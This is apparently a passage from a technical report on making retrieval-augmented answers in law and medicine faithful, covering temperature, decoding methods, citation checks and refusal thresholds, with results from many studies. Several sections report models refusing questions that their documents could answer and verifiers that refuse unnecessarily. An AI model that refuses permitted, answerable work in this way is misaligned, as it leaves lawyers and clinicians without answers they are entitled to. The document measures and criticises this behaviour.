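Once the best passages are in the prompt, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and engineers can influence how it picks each token. The usual advice for medical and legal systems is to set a low temperature. One stronger method gives the passages more weight in each choice, and another uses software to copy whole sentences from the source.

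### What temperature changes

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature *T* controls how strongly those probabilities favour the highest score. For a token *i* with score *s*ᵢ:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose the model is about to write how many years a consumer has to sue a credit reporting agency, and only three words are likely enough to matter. "Two" has a score of 2, "five" has 1 and "one" has 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "two" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. At a temperature of 0.2, dividing the scores by the temperature gives 10, 5 and 0, and "two" becomes nearly certain.

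| Temperature | "two" | "five" | "one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula does not work at zero, so the software simply picks the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

Suppose that the search returned the wrong statute, or that the model's parametric memory outweighs the right statute, so that "one" scores 2 and the correct word, "two", scores 1. At a temperature of 1, the model still writes "two" about a quarter of the time. At 0.2, it does so in fewer than one answer in a hundred. Low temperature keeps the model from randomly departing from the most likely wording, so when that wording is wrong, the error becomes almost certain.

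Low temperature should help most with exact quotation. Suppose a model is quoting 30 tokens of a statute, and at each step the right token has a probability of 0.98 and a single wrong token has the remaining 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the model gets the whole quotation right only 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). At 0.2, the odds in favour of the right token at each step rise from 49:1 to about 280 million:1 (49⁵:1), so an error is practically impossible. But this works only if the right token is the most likely one at all 30 steps.

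### Repeatable answers can be wrong

The primer *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine* recommends starting with a temperature of 0 to get reproducible results. Reproducibility helps a researcher rerunning an experiment, or a hospital investigating why its software gave a certain dose. But it doesn't make answers faithful to their sources, since a system can repeat the same unsupported claim every time.

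In *Graph retrieval augmented large language models*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested their system, which uses a knowledge graph to diagnose rare genetic diseases from facial features. They asked it each question five times to measure consistency. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o with retrieval gave its most common answer about 96% of the time. It was similarly consistent on cases that were missing from the graph, but it diagnosed at most 71.6% of those correctly. Song and colleagues point out that identical questions retrieve identical evidence, so the answers stay stable even if that evidence contains errors.

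A temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers either. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may differ too. Answers can also change when a vendor updates the model or serving software, or when added documents change which passages a RAG system retrieves.

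A model's error rate can differ between servers even at temperature 0. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, asked models questions whose answers were not in the supplied documents. At temperature 0, one large model, Qwen3 235B, invented answers to 24.0% of these questions on one server and 21.6% on another with the same type of processor.

For an audit, saving the prompt, passages and answer is more dependable than trying to regenerate the answer. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a legal search project, generated its test questions at the default temperature by mistake instead of at 0. Other researchers can still recompute its results because the team saved the questions.

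### Tests of temperature

Part of the case for low temperature comes from early tests on older models. *Clinical Text Summarization* tested GPT-3.5 at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and used the lowest for every other model in the study because it worked best. The paper also describes a low value as intuitively suited to a task in which hallucinations are unwelcome. In contrast, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze, 2024) tested nine models on multiple-choice problems and found no statistically significant effect from varying temperature between 0 and 1.

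Changing the prompt can reduce hallucinations where lowering the temperature does not. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 simulated clinical cases that doctors had checked. Each case contained one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a medical condition, and a response counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on it. With standard settings, the models hallucinated 66% of the time on average. A cautionary prompt cut the average to 44% and the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 brought no significant improvement.

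Omar and colleagues did not use retrieval, but their result fits the arithmetic above. The prompt already contained the false detail, and the most likely continuation was often to discuss it as if it were real. An incorrect retrieved passage could have the same effect, and lowering the temperature would not prevent this.

Extracting facts from supplied text is closer to what a RAG system does. In *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, GPT-4o's extraction accuracy was 98.3% at temperature 0, 98.2% at 1 and 98.1% at 1.5. At temperature 2, it produced correctly formatted output for only 93.3% of trials, though that output was no less accurate.

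Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, gave four small models medical questions with relevant text. Their software converted each answer and the supplied text into graphs of facts and scored how similar the graphs were from 0 to 1, a rough measure of faithfulness.

| Model | Consumer questions, temperature 0 | Consumer questions, temperature 1 | Research questions, temperature 0 | Research questions, temperature 1 |
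|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.724 | 0.703 | 0.657 | 0.647 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.703 | 0.701 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.736 | 0.722 | 0.733 | 0.700 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.646 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.457 |

Three models' scores barely changed as the temperature rose, and Gemma and Mistral scored slightly higher at 0.3 than at 0. Only the score of Falcon-7B, which the researchers included as a baseline, fell sharply. The other three had gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests. This may have concentrated their probabilities on fewer tokens, so that a high temperature had less effect. All four models are at least two years old.

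Temperature is only one of the settings that control how a model picks tokens. *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 decoding methods on five medical tasks, using 100 examples per task and open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once and extends the most probable ones, performed best on average. Unlike greedy decoding, it can find an answer that starts with a less likely word but is more probable as a whole.

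Presacan and colleagues found that decoding methods without randomness beat random ones by a median of 0.0029 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text that runs from 0 to 1. The gap was statistically significant but tiny. Some individual gaps were larger. When the model MedAlpaca answered medical questions, beam search scored 0.420, greedy decoding 0.384 and the best temperature setting 0.362. Within any single task, though, no difference between two methods was statistically significant. The study did not measure faithfulness.

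### The largest test on supplied documents

Roig's study is the most relevant to legal and medical systems because it measured invented answers directly. It tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting. A program wrote the documents from a database using fixed templates, so software could mark the answers without a human or AI judge. Trap questions asked about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details missing from a particular document. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions to which a model invented an answer.

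Roig concludes that a temperature of 0 can increase fabrication for most models. Across 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware, one of the higher temperatures had the lowest fabrication rate in 48, and zero had the lowest in 42. But this compares zero with the best of three other settings. If temperature made no difference and all four settings were equally likely to have the lowest rate, zero would have it in only about 23 of the 90 combinations.

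That does not prove a temperature of 0 is best, either. Eight nearly identical runs average out less random variation than eight varied ones, so the average for temperature 0 is more likely to be the highest or lowest by chance. The safest conclusion is that temperature has little consistent effect on fabrication.

Temperature also had little effect on overall accuracy. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, accuracy typically differed by about two percentage points between a model's best and worst temperatures, compared with more than 70 points between the best and worst models. Prompt length also had a large effect on some models. GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7% of trap questions at 32,000 tokens and about 70% at 200,000, even at its best temperature.

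A clear drawback of temperature 0 was that some models got stuck repeating text until they reached the length limit. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, this happened in 14.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses at temperature 0, 6.3% at 0.7 and 2.1% at 1. Repeating a phrase can make another repetition more likely, and at temperature 0 there is no randomness to break the loop. Few models had this problem at 32,000 tokens, and a prompt containing ten passages of a few hundred words each is much shorter than that. The risk is mainly for systems that load whole case files or patient records.

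### What nobody has isolated

No published study appears to have changed only the temperature of a working legal or medical RAG system and counted unsupported claims. Song and colleagues come closest in medicine. They ran three GPT models at six temperatures from 0 to 1, with and without retrieval, and measured diagnostic accuracy. Retrieval reduced the variation in accuracy across temperatures by 54% on average. This makes sense because a relevant passage raises the probability of the right answer and leaves less for other tokens. Part of the reduction may be a ceiling effect, since accuracy already near 95% has little room to rise.

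Other studies vary the temperature on classification tasks. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) has models label documents in a legal review, repeated at temperatures between 0.1 and 0.5. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* combines retrieval with four temperatures to classify research papers. Neither measures whether each claim in a written answer follows from the retrieved passages.

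A low temperature is still a reasonable default for extracting or quoting text, because random variation has no benefit there. The case for it is weaker when a clinician wants a list of possible diagnoses. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* raises the concern that a low temperature may lead a model to favour the most probable diagnoses and overlook rarer ones.

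### When the developer fixes the temperature

Some developers no longer let users choose the temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, accepted only the default of 1 when it reasoned before answering. In its 2025 documentation for Gemini 3, Google allowed other values but strongly recommended 1, warning that lower ones could cause loops or worse performance. Rules for the models of late 2026 may differ, so engineers have to check the documentation for the exact model and mode. Lawyers and clinicians who use an ordinary chat website usually cannot change the setting.

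The standard advice to use temperature 0 is therefore impossible to follow with some models and may be counterproductive with others. This is probably a small loss for faithfulness. In *Configuration over content*, an audit of AI-written literature reviews, a model invented 1 of 71 references with reasoning on and 21 of 54 with it off. The samples are too small for a precise comparison, and the questions may also have differed, but the gap is far larger than the usual effect of temperature. A team that gains reasoning but loses control of the temperature may well get more faithful answers.

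The team can also change the prompt. In a legal RAG system described in *All for law and law for all* (2025), GPT-4o-mini consistently got higher faithfulness scores with a prompt written for legal work than with two more general prompts. With the legal prompt, it also scored higher than the smaller LLaMA-3-8B did with any of the three. An automatic tool assigned the scores.

### Giving the passages more weight

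A low temperature favours the likeliest token whether it comes from the passages or from parametric memory. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to separate the two. The software computes each token's score twice, once with the passages in the prompt and once without them, and then increases the difference:

adjusted score = (1 + *α*) · (score with passages) − *α* · (score without passages)

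The setting *α* controls the strength of the correction, and *α* = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose the passage states a two-year limit, but the model has seen many texts about one-year limits in training. With *α* = 0.5:

| Next word | Score with passage | Score without passage | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "one" | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 |
| "two" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.0 |

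Ordinary decoding at temperature 0 would produce "one", but context-aware decoding produces "two" because the passage raised the score of "two" and lowered the score of "one". It can therefore correct an error that ordinary decoding at temperature 0 would repeat on every run.

The same mechanism is harmful if the passage is wrong. If the search returns *TRW v. Andrews*, whose rule Congress changed in 2003, the method pushes the model toward the old rule and away from anything it learned about the amendment in training. The method also runs the model twice for each token and requires access to the model's full scores, which most commercial services do not provide.

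*CoCoLex* (Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2025) tested context-aware decoding on five legal datasets with two 7-billion-parameter models. An automatic tool scored faithfulness from 0 to 100. On short questions about contracts, the method raised the score from 76.3 to 79.6 for Mistral and from 73.2 to 74.7 for Saul, a model trained on legal text, but fluency and coherence fell slightly. On questions about Australian law, faithfulness stayed about the same.

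Both faithfulness and correctness fell on the other three datasets, which covered Abu Dhabi financial regulations, US federal cases and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Santosh and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly for short answers. A variant that adjusts *α* at every step, according to how much the passages change the probabilities, did slightly better on long answers but also lowered faithfulness on those three datasets. The tests used documents already known to be relevant, so they did not include errors from retrieving the wrong case.

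Their own method, CoCoLex, encourages the model to copy. It computes a second set of probabilities from the passages by finding places where the model's internal state resembles its current one and looking at which token came next there. It then mixes the two sets:

*p* = *λ* · *p*(model) + (1 − *λ*) · *p*(copy)

The weight *λ* falls as the model's prediction becomes less certain, so copying has more influence where that prediction is least reliable. The software measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many tokens have similar probabilities. It divides the entropy by its maximum possible value to get a number *h* between 0 and 1, and sets *λ* = exp(−*h*).

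This constraint is mild because even at maximum uncertainty, *λ* is 0.37, which leaves the model's own probabilities with more than a third of the weight. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, copying would get about 8%. The software also smooths *λ* over recent steps. Santosh and colleagues nevertheless report that CoCoLex improved faithfulness and correctness more than context-aware decoding did, especially in long answers. CoCoLex makes copying more likely but does not guarantee that a quotation is exact.

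### Building answers from source sentences

Software can guarantee exact wording by copying whole sentences itself. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, built such a system for questions about patients' hospital records:

1. A model marks the sentences in the record that are relevant to the question.
2. A language model writes a template for the answer, with gaps for the evidence.
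3. The software fills the gaps with the marked sentences, word for word, and adds their numbers as citations.

Their example answer, about a patient with a ruptured aneurysm, shows that a template can still turn an accurate sentence into a false claim about cause. The template began "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:", and the software added three accurate sentences from the record. The first two described the patient's transfer for emergency repair of the rupture and the operation itself. The third described how well the wound was healing, which cannot be a reason for the operation. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that templates can introduce subtle errors and recommend checking them.

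They entered the system in a 2025 competition in which 29 teams built systems to answer patients' questions from hospital notes. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) reports results for 24 of the teams on 100 test cases. The notes averaged 26 sentences per case, and annotators had marked which sentences an answer needed to cite. The overall score was the average of a citation score and a score for similarity to a reference text. The organisers' baseline was Llama 3.3 70B with a simple prompt.

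The organisers scored the systems twice. The first time, they used preliminary annotations and compared each answer with the questions and the essential sentences from the notes. The second time, they used corrected annotations and answers written by clinicians.

| Measure | Verbatim system, first scoring | Baseline, first scoring | Verbatim system, second scoring | Baseline, second scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
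| Overall score | 42.0 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 38.1 |
| Essential sentences that the answers cited | 56.8% | 21.9% | 66.4% | 32.8% |
| Cited sentences that were essential | 48.1% | 71.6% | 34.3% | 65.3% |

The verbatim system's large lead almost disappeared under the second scoring. The first method favoured copying because the reference text consisted largely of sentences from the notes. The system also cited far more of the essential sentences than the baseline. But under the second scoring, only about a third of its citations were to essential sentences, so a clinician would have had to read a lot of less relevant evidence.

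These results do not measure how well verbatim answers prevent unsupported claims. The citation score measures whether a system chose the right sentences, not whether the rest of the answer follows from them. The task also limited answers to 75 words, so a language model often had to shorten the assembled text, and the shortened answers were no longer strictly verbatim. Soni and colleagues relied on automatic scores and had not yet carried out their planned human evaluation.

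In legal work, software that copies every quotation from the database cannot invent quotations like those that troubled the court in *Farris*, as long as no model rewrites the answer afterwards. But a template could still introduce a real quotation by wrongly saying that the court reversed a sentence it upheld. Introductions that lawyers write in advance, such as "The statute provides:", would leave less room for such errors, though the answers would be stiffer and explain less. The gabapentin question suits this approach because a clinician mainly needs the right row of the dosing table, copied exactly, with the label version beside it.

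## Checking citations and refusing to answer

A model can quote a source exactly but introduce the quotation with a false statement, so a system that has to source its answers needs to check each draft before anyone reads it. The software can then release a sentence, have the model repair it, or delete it, or it can refuse to answer the question.

### One faulty sentence

Suppose the search for the credit-reporting deadline returns five passages, with section 1681p as passage 2. The model writes, "A consumer can sue within two years of discovering the violation, however old it is (passage 2)." The phrase "however old it is" is wrong because the statute also sets a limit of five years from the violation.

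| Check | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a citation? | Looks for a passage label in the sentence | Pass |
| Does the source exist? | Confirms that the prompt included a passage 2 | Pass |
| Does the source apply? | Compares the recorded dates and jurisdiction with the question | Pass |
| Do the texts share words? | Counts the sentence's words that also occur in the passage | Pass |
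| Does the source support the sentence? | Has a model label the claim entailed, neutral or contradicted | Should fail |

The first two checks are reliable and take little computation. A lookup in a case-law database would also catch an invented case, and an exact text search for each quotation would have flagged the ones in *Farris*. Only the last check compares the meaning of the two texts, and it is the least reliable of the five.

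If the sentence fails, the software can send it back to the model with the reason it failed. The model might then write "within two years of discovering the violation or five years of the violation itself, whichever ends first". The new sentence has to go through the same checks, because a repair can introduce another error. Deleting the faulty sentence is simpler but can do harm, for example by removing an exception and leaving only the general rule. In this example, deletion would leave an answer with no deadline, so the system should refuse to answer.

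### Asking the model to cite

The simplest step is to tell the model to cite a source for everything it writes. Pawlik and Deniziak (2026) tested this in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, using 500 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Six open models of 8 to 35 billion parameters answered from textbook passages. One prompt required a source label for every claim. Another prompt, for step-by-step clinical reasoning, lowered accuracy for all six models.

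Software compared the short character sequences in each sentence with those in the retrieved text and flagged the sentence as unsupported if the cosine similarity was below 0.22. Even with the strict citation prompt, it flagged 87–88% of sentences from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

That figure is probably far too high. Like a count of shared words, the measure can give a low score to an accurate paraphrase. A single sentence also covers only a small part of a 250-token passage, which keeps the similarity low even when the passage supports the sentence.

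Pawlik and Deniziak conclude that strict citation is the safest of their prompts, but their measure is too crude to establish that. Their account of the errors is more useful. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 often answered correctly from parametric memory, ignoring the lack of support in the passages or inventing citations. Command R tended to do the opposite, following incomplete passages to a wrong conclusion. Checking for invented labels would catch some of the answers from memory, but it would not catch wrong conclusions drawn from incomplete passages.

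### CiteGuard-RAG

Barua, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard-RAG*, built a system that checks every sentence before releasing an answer:

1. Hybrid search finds eight passages, and up to four go to the model.
2. The model drafts an answer at temperature 0, with instructions to cite its sources and to refuse if they are insufficient.
3. The software splits the draft into sentences. A sentence passes if its label refers to a retrieved passage and the cited text is similar enough to it.
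4. If the draft fails, the model gets one more attempt, with feedback and a stricter prompt.
5. If the second draft fails too, the user gets a standard refusal.

"Similar enough" means that at least 10% of the sentence's words occur in the cited passage, or that the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. Five of the 15 different words in the faulty sentence about the deadline ("years", "of", "the", "violation" and "is") occur in section 1681p. That is an overlap of 33%, so CiteGuard-RAG would accept the sentence.

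The main test used 150 questions about 18 American housing-law documents, which did not contain answers to 27 of the questions. Disabling the validation step did not change retrieval accuracy, but the other scores fell sharply.

| Measure | Validation on | Validation off |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Accurate, grounded answers | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Valid citations | 98.3% | 12.3% |
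| Hallucination rate | 0.0% | 18.6% |

Barua and colleagues conclude that good retrieval is not enough and that validation is the main safeguard against unsupported text. The first claim is sound, but the second depends on a score that comes largely from the system's own checks. The 0% means that its validation criteria detected no unsupported claims in the answers it released. The researchers acknowledge that this result does not rule out legal or factual errors, and that the similarity checks can miss complex legal reasoning.

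The size of the collapse is also hard to explain. With validation on, the system regenerated only 0.9% of answers, so nearly all the first drafts must have passed or been proper refusals. Removing a check that changes so few drafts should hardly affect accuracy. The "off" setting may also have removed the instruction to cite, leaving the model to give reasonable answers without citation labels. That would explain why most answers in that setting were apparently neither accurate and grounded nor hallucinated.

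The comparisons with other settings have a similar problem. The scores for every rejected embedding model, search method and passage size correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 65, but the chosen settings' score of 99.1% does not. The chosen settings were apparently tested on a different set of questions.

Results on other documents were much weaker and probably more realistic. On 200 questions about privacy policies, every citation referred to a retrieved passage, but only 68.5% of answers were accurate. On 50 questions about commercial contracts, every citation was again valid, but only 36% of answers met the similarity test for evidence. A perfect citation score can therefore mean only that the system retrieved the passages it cited.

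### Refusal as a threshold

A system that can refuse needs a rule for when to do so. The usual one gives the evidence a score *s*, which might come from a re-ranker, an inference model or a separate model that judges whether the passages suffice. The system answers if

*s* ≥ *τ*

and refuses otherwise. The threshold *τ* is a choice about which mistakes to accept.

Suppose 100 questions produce these evidence scores, and the developers know from testing how many answers in each group would be right:

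| Evidence score | Questions | Right if answered | Wrong if answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Below 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Raising the threshold removes the groups one at a time, from the bottom:

| Threshold | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never refuse) | 78 | 22 | 0 | 22% |
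| 0.4 | 76 | 14 | 10 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 68 | 7 | 25 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

The first increase in the threshold prevents eight wrong answers but loses two right ones, while the last prevents five wrong answers and loses 20 right ones. At a threshold of 0.8, the system refuses 30 of the 78 questions that it would have answered correctly.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If one wrong answer does as much harm as losing *c* right answers, the system should answer only when the probability *p* of being right satisfies

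*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With *c* = 1, the system needs a probability just above 50% to answer. With *c* = 10, it needs about 91%, which only the top group reaches. A lawyer who will read every cited source anyway might accept a lower *c* than a clinician choosing a dose between appointments.

A refusal threshold that works for one collection of documents may not work for another. With the same validation method, CiteGuard-RAG refused 1.8% of the answerable questions on housing law, 18.7% on privacy policies and 56% on contracts. A system tuned on leases and then sold for contract review would refuse more than half of the questions it could answer.

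Models also refuse too often even without added software. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined to answer when the documents contained the answer. The rate was 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 21.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.0% for the much larger Qwen3-235B. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored notably well on questions where refusing was right, so a benchmark that tested only those questions would have missed its unnecessary refusals.

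### Whether models notice a gap

A passage can name the right statute and the right parties and still lack a fact needed to answer the question. Joren and colleagues (2025) called context sufficient if a careful reader could answer from it alone. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) cites their finding that wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Related but inadequate passages apparently led the model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

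Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They used 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without, from six general-knowledge datasets. These are some of the results:

| Model | Answered despite insufficient evidence | Refused despite sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
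| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

No model did well in both columns. SmolLM2 has the fewest false refusals only because it almost never refuses. The largest Qwen3 model made fewer errors of both kinds than the smallest, which suggests that size helps, but it still answered nearly half of the questions it should have refused.

Small models did much better at this in other tests. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters similar instructions and five related passages that did not contain the answer. The models answered at most 3% of the questions. The results probably differ because Setiawan removed every passage that contained the answer, while many of Chen and colleagues' questions came with part of the evidence but lacked one necessary piece. Setiawan's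 software also forced the models to choose between "answer" and "abstain", which may have made them abstain more often.

In law and medicine, the retrieved text often answers only part of a question. It may give a rule without its exception, or a dose without the patient's kidney function. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested such cases with three-part questions on subjects such as UK immigration and university admission, where the supplied text covered only some of the parts. With no instruction to stay within the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the text and to say which parts it did not cover cut these rates to 0% and 6%. With that instruction, Llama also withheld answers to 7% of the parts that the text did cover.

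That is a large gain for one sentence, although the test had only 30 cases, all by one person. Most of the remaining errors were overstatements. One text said that most programmes require a test score of 6.5, but a model wrote that the score needed was 6.5. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no". The faulty sentence about the deadline makes much the same mistake, because it states a real rule but leaves out a limit that may decide a legal case.

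Overstatements are also hard to detect. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the instructed models added unsupported claims to 2% and 8% of the covered parts. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 judging the same answers, the figures were 17% and 19%. Mohammadi labelled 30 of the parts by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. Some of the disagreements came from Mohammadi's mistakes.

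A standard faithfulness score can penalise an honest refusal. RAGAS, for example, counts a sentence such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the retrieved passages do not state it. It marked down all 20 answers that Mohammadi checked with it, including five in which hand labelling found no unsupported claims. A system that used this score to decide which answers to release would need to exempt refusals.

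More reasoning does not reliably make models abstain when they should. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that leading models of the time, including reasoning models, struggled to abstain on most kinds of unanswerable question. Setiawan also found little change from asking small models to reason first about whether the passages were sufficient.

### How often leading models guess

The models of late 2026 still differ widely in how readily they decline to answer when they don't know. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves refusals neutral. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon,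 and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Models that guess more do not necessarily know less. We can infer from the published scores that, out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 right and about 5 wrong and declines the rest, while Claude Opus 5.5 gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. Claude therefore gives about seven more right answers but 12 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, these additional answers do more harm than good, and the net harm is much greater at *c* = 10.

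These figures come from questions asked without supporting documents, so they do not show how the models behave when a passage is incomplete. They still matter when choosing a model for a RAG system, because a model that readily guesses from memory may also guess when the search finds nothing useful.

### Checking the evidence first

A separate check can judge whether the retrieved passages answer the question before the model writes anything. Similarity between the question and the passage is a poor basis for this check. Chen and colleagues counted how many of a question's words appeared in a passage from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test. The count ranked answerable questions above unrelated ones 99.3% of the time, but above unanswerable questions that annotators had written about the same passage only 57.3% of the time, barely better than chance. Legal near misses, such as the right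 statute but the wrong subsection, resemble these same-passage questions.

Their own tool, RINSE, adds three scores. The first measures whether the passages cover every part of the question, and the second whether any passage offers an answer. The third is a small language model's rating of whether the passages together are sufficient. RINSE ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model and 74.6% for the best earlier method.

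This is promising, but ranking two sets of evidence is easier than setting a threshold. Even if the sufficient evidence scores higher for every question, the sufficient evidence for one question can score lower than the insufficient evidence for another. A single *τ* would then misclassify at least one of them. RINSE also has no published test on legal or medical documents, so a developer would have to calibrate its threshold on questions from the system's own collection.

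### Searching again

If the evidence falls short, the system can search again before it refuses. *MedTrust-RAG* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this for medical exam questions. A verifier model reads the retrieved documents and writes either a line of reasoning with citations or a description of what is missing. The software adds the missing point to the query and repeats the search, for up to three rounds. For the gabapentin question, a first search might find only the standard dose. The verifier could then flag reduced kidney function as missing, and the next search would look for the dosing table.

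Across three sets of exam questions, accuracy averaged 64.1% with Llama 3.1 8B and 72.6% with Qwen3-8B, which was 2.7 and 2.4 percentage points higher than the best RAG method in the comparison. Repeated searching accounts for only part of the improvement, because Ning and colleagues also trained the verifier on examples of good and bad reasoning. Removing only the extra searches lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the exam and the model.

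The final step is wrong for professional use because the system answers from parametric memory if all the rounds fail. A clinician would then get an answer for which the verifier had found no adequate source. Answering anyway makes sense in a multiple-choice exam, where a guess may earn a mark and a refusal never does. The system could refuse instead, but then the accuracy figures would no longer apply.

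An automatic check found that the verifier's rate of unnecessary refusal on one exam was still 49.1% after training, down from 63.3%. On another exam, 43.0% of the reasoning did not follow from the cited documents after training, compared with 57.9% before. Extra rounds of checking can therefore raise exam scores while much of the cited reasoning remains unsupported.

### What a checker cannot see

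Suppose 10 drafts in 100 contain an error and a checker catches 80% of the errors, leaving two. If the checker tends to misread the same provisions as the model that wrote the drafts, it might catch only 30% of the errors, leaving seven. Using one model for both jobs makes this more likely. In Mohammadi's test without the added instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 found added claims in 25% of the covered parts of its own answers, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 56% of those parts. For Llama's answers, the figures were closer, at 26% for Haiku and 41% for Sonnet. Haiku may be biased towards its own writing, but it flagged fewer parts than Sonnet in both models' answers, and differences in the two models' writing styles could also explain why the gap was larger for Haiku's answers.

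A false passage is even harder to detect. Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and put the altered passage among four that contained no answer. The three small models were told to abstain if the context was insufficient, but they still answered 41.6% of these questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. It is a little harsh to count this as a failure, because the prompt also told the models to use only the passages, and repeating the error was faithful to them. But a real user would still receive a false answer with a working citation.

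Setiawan then had each model answer again without any passages, and made the system abstain if a confident answer from memory disagreed with the first one. This cut the answer rate on misleading passages to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. A less strict version used an inference model to test whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. It kept more of the correct answers but could not help when the memory and the passage contained the same error. Comparison with memory is also risky where the law or a drug label has recently changed, because the system may reject a correct passage that disagrees with its outdated memory.

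A checker's most basic limit is that it usually has access only to what the search returned. If the search missed a rule's exception, or a later decision that overruled the cited case, even a perfect checker would approve the answer. MedTrust-RAG can search again, but only for gaps that its verifier detects, and the old case may contain no sign that a newer one exists.

A checker could run a separate search for each cited authority. For a case, it could search a citator, a database that records how later decisions have treated the case. For a drug label, it could look up the latest version. These searches would find some of what the first search missed, but CiteGuard-RAG checks drafts only against the passages already retrieved, so its results don't show how much a separate search would help.

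## What the added steps cost in time and money

Looking up every cited authority a second time, or having a model check every claim, makes the user wait longer and costs more money. Whether a step is worthwhile depends on how much it improves the answer, but few studies report both the improvement and the added time and cost.

### A model of the waiting time

If the steps run one after another, the total time is roughly:

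*T* = *S* + *n* · *r* / *P* + *I* / *u* + *O* / *w* + *C*

*S* is the search time. The re-ranker scores *n* candidates, *P* at a time, and each takes *r* seconds. The model reads a prompt of *I* tokens at *u* tokens a second and writes *O* tokens at *w* tokens a second. *C* is the time for checks.

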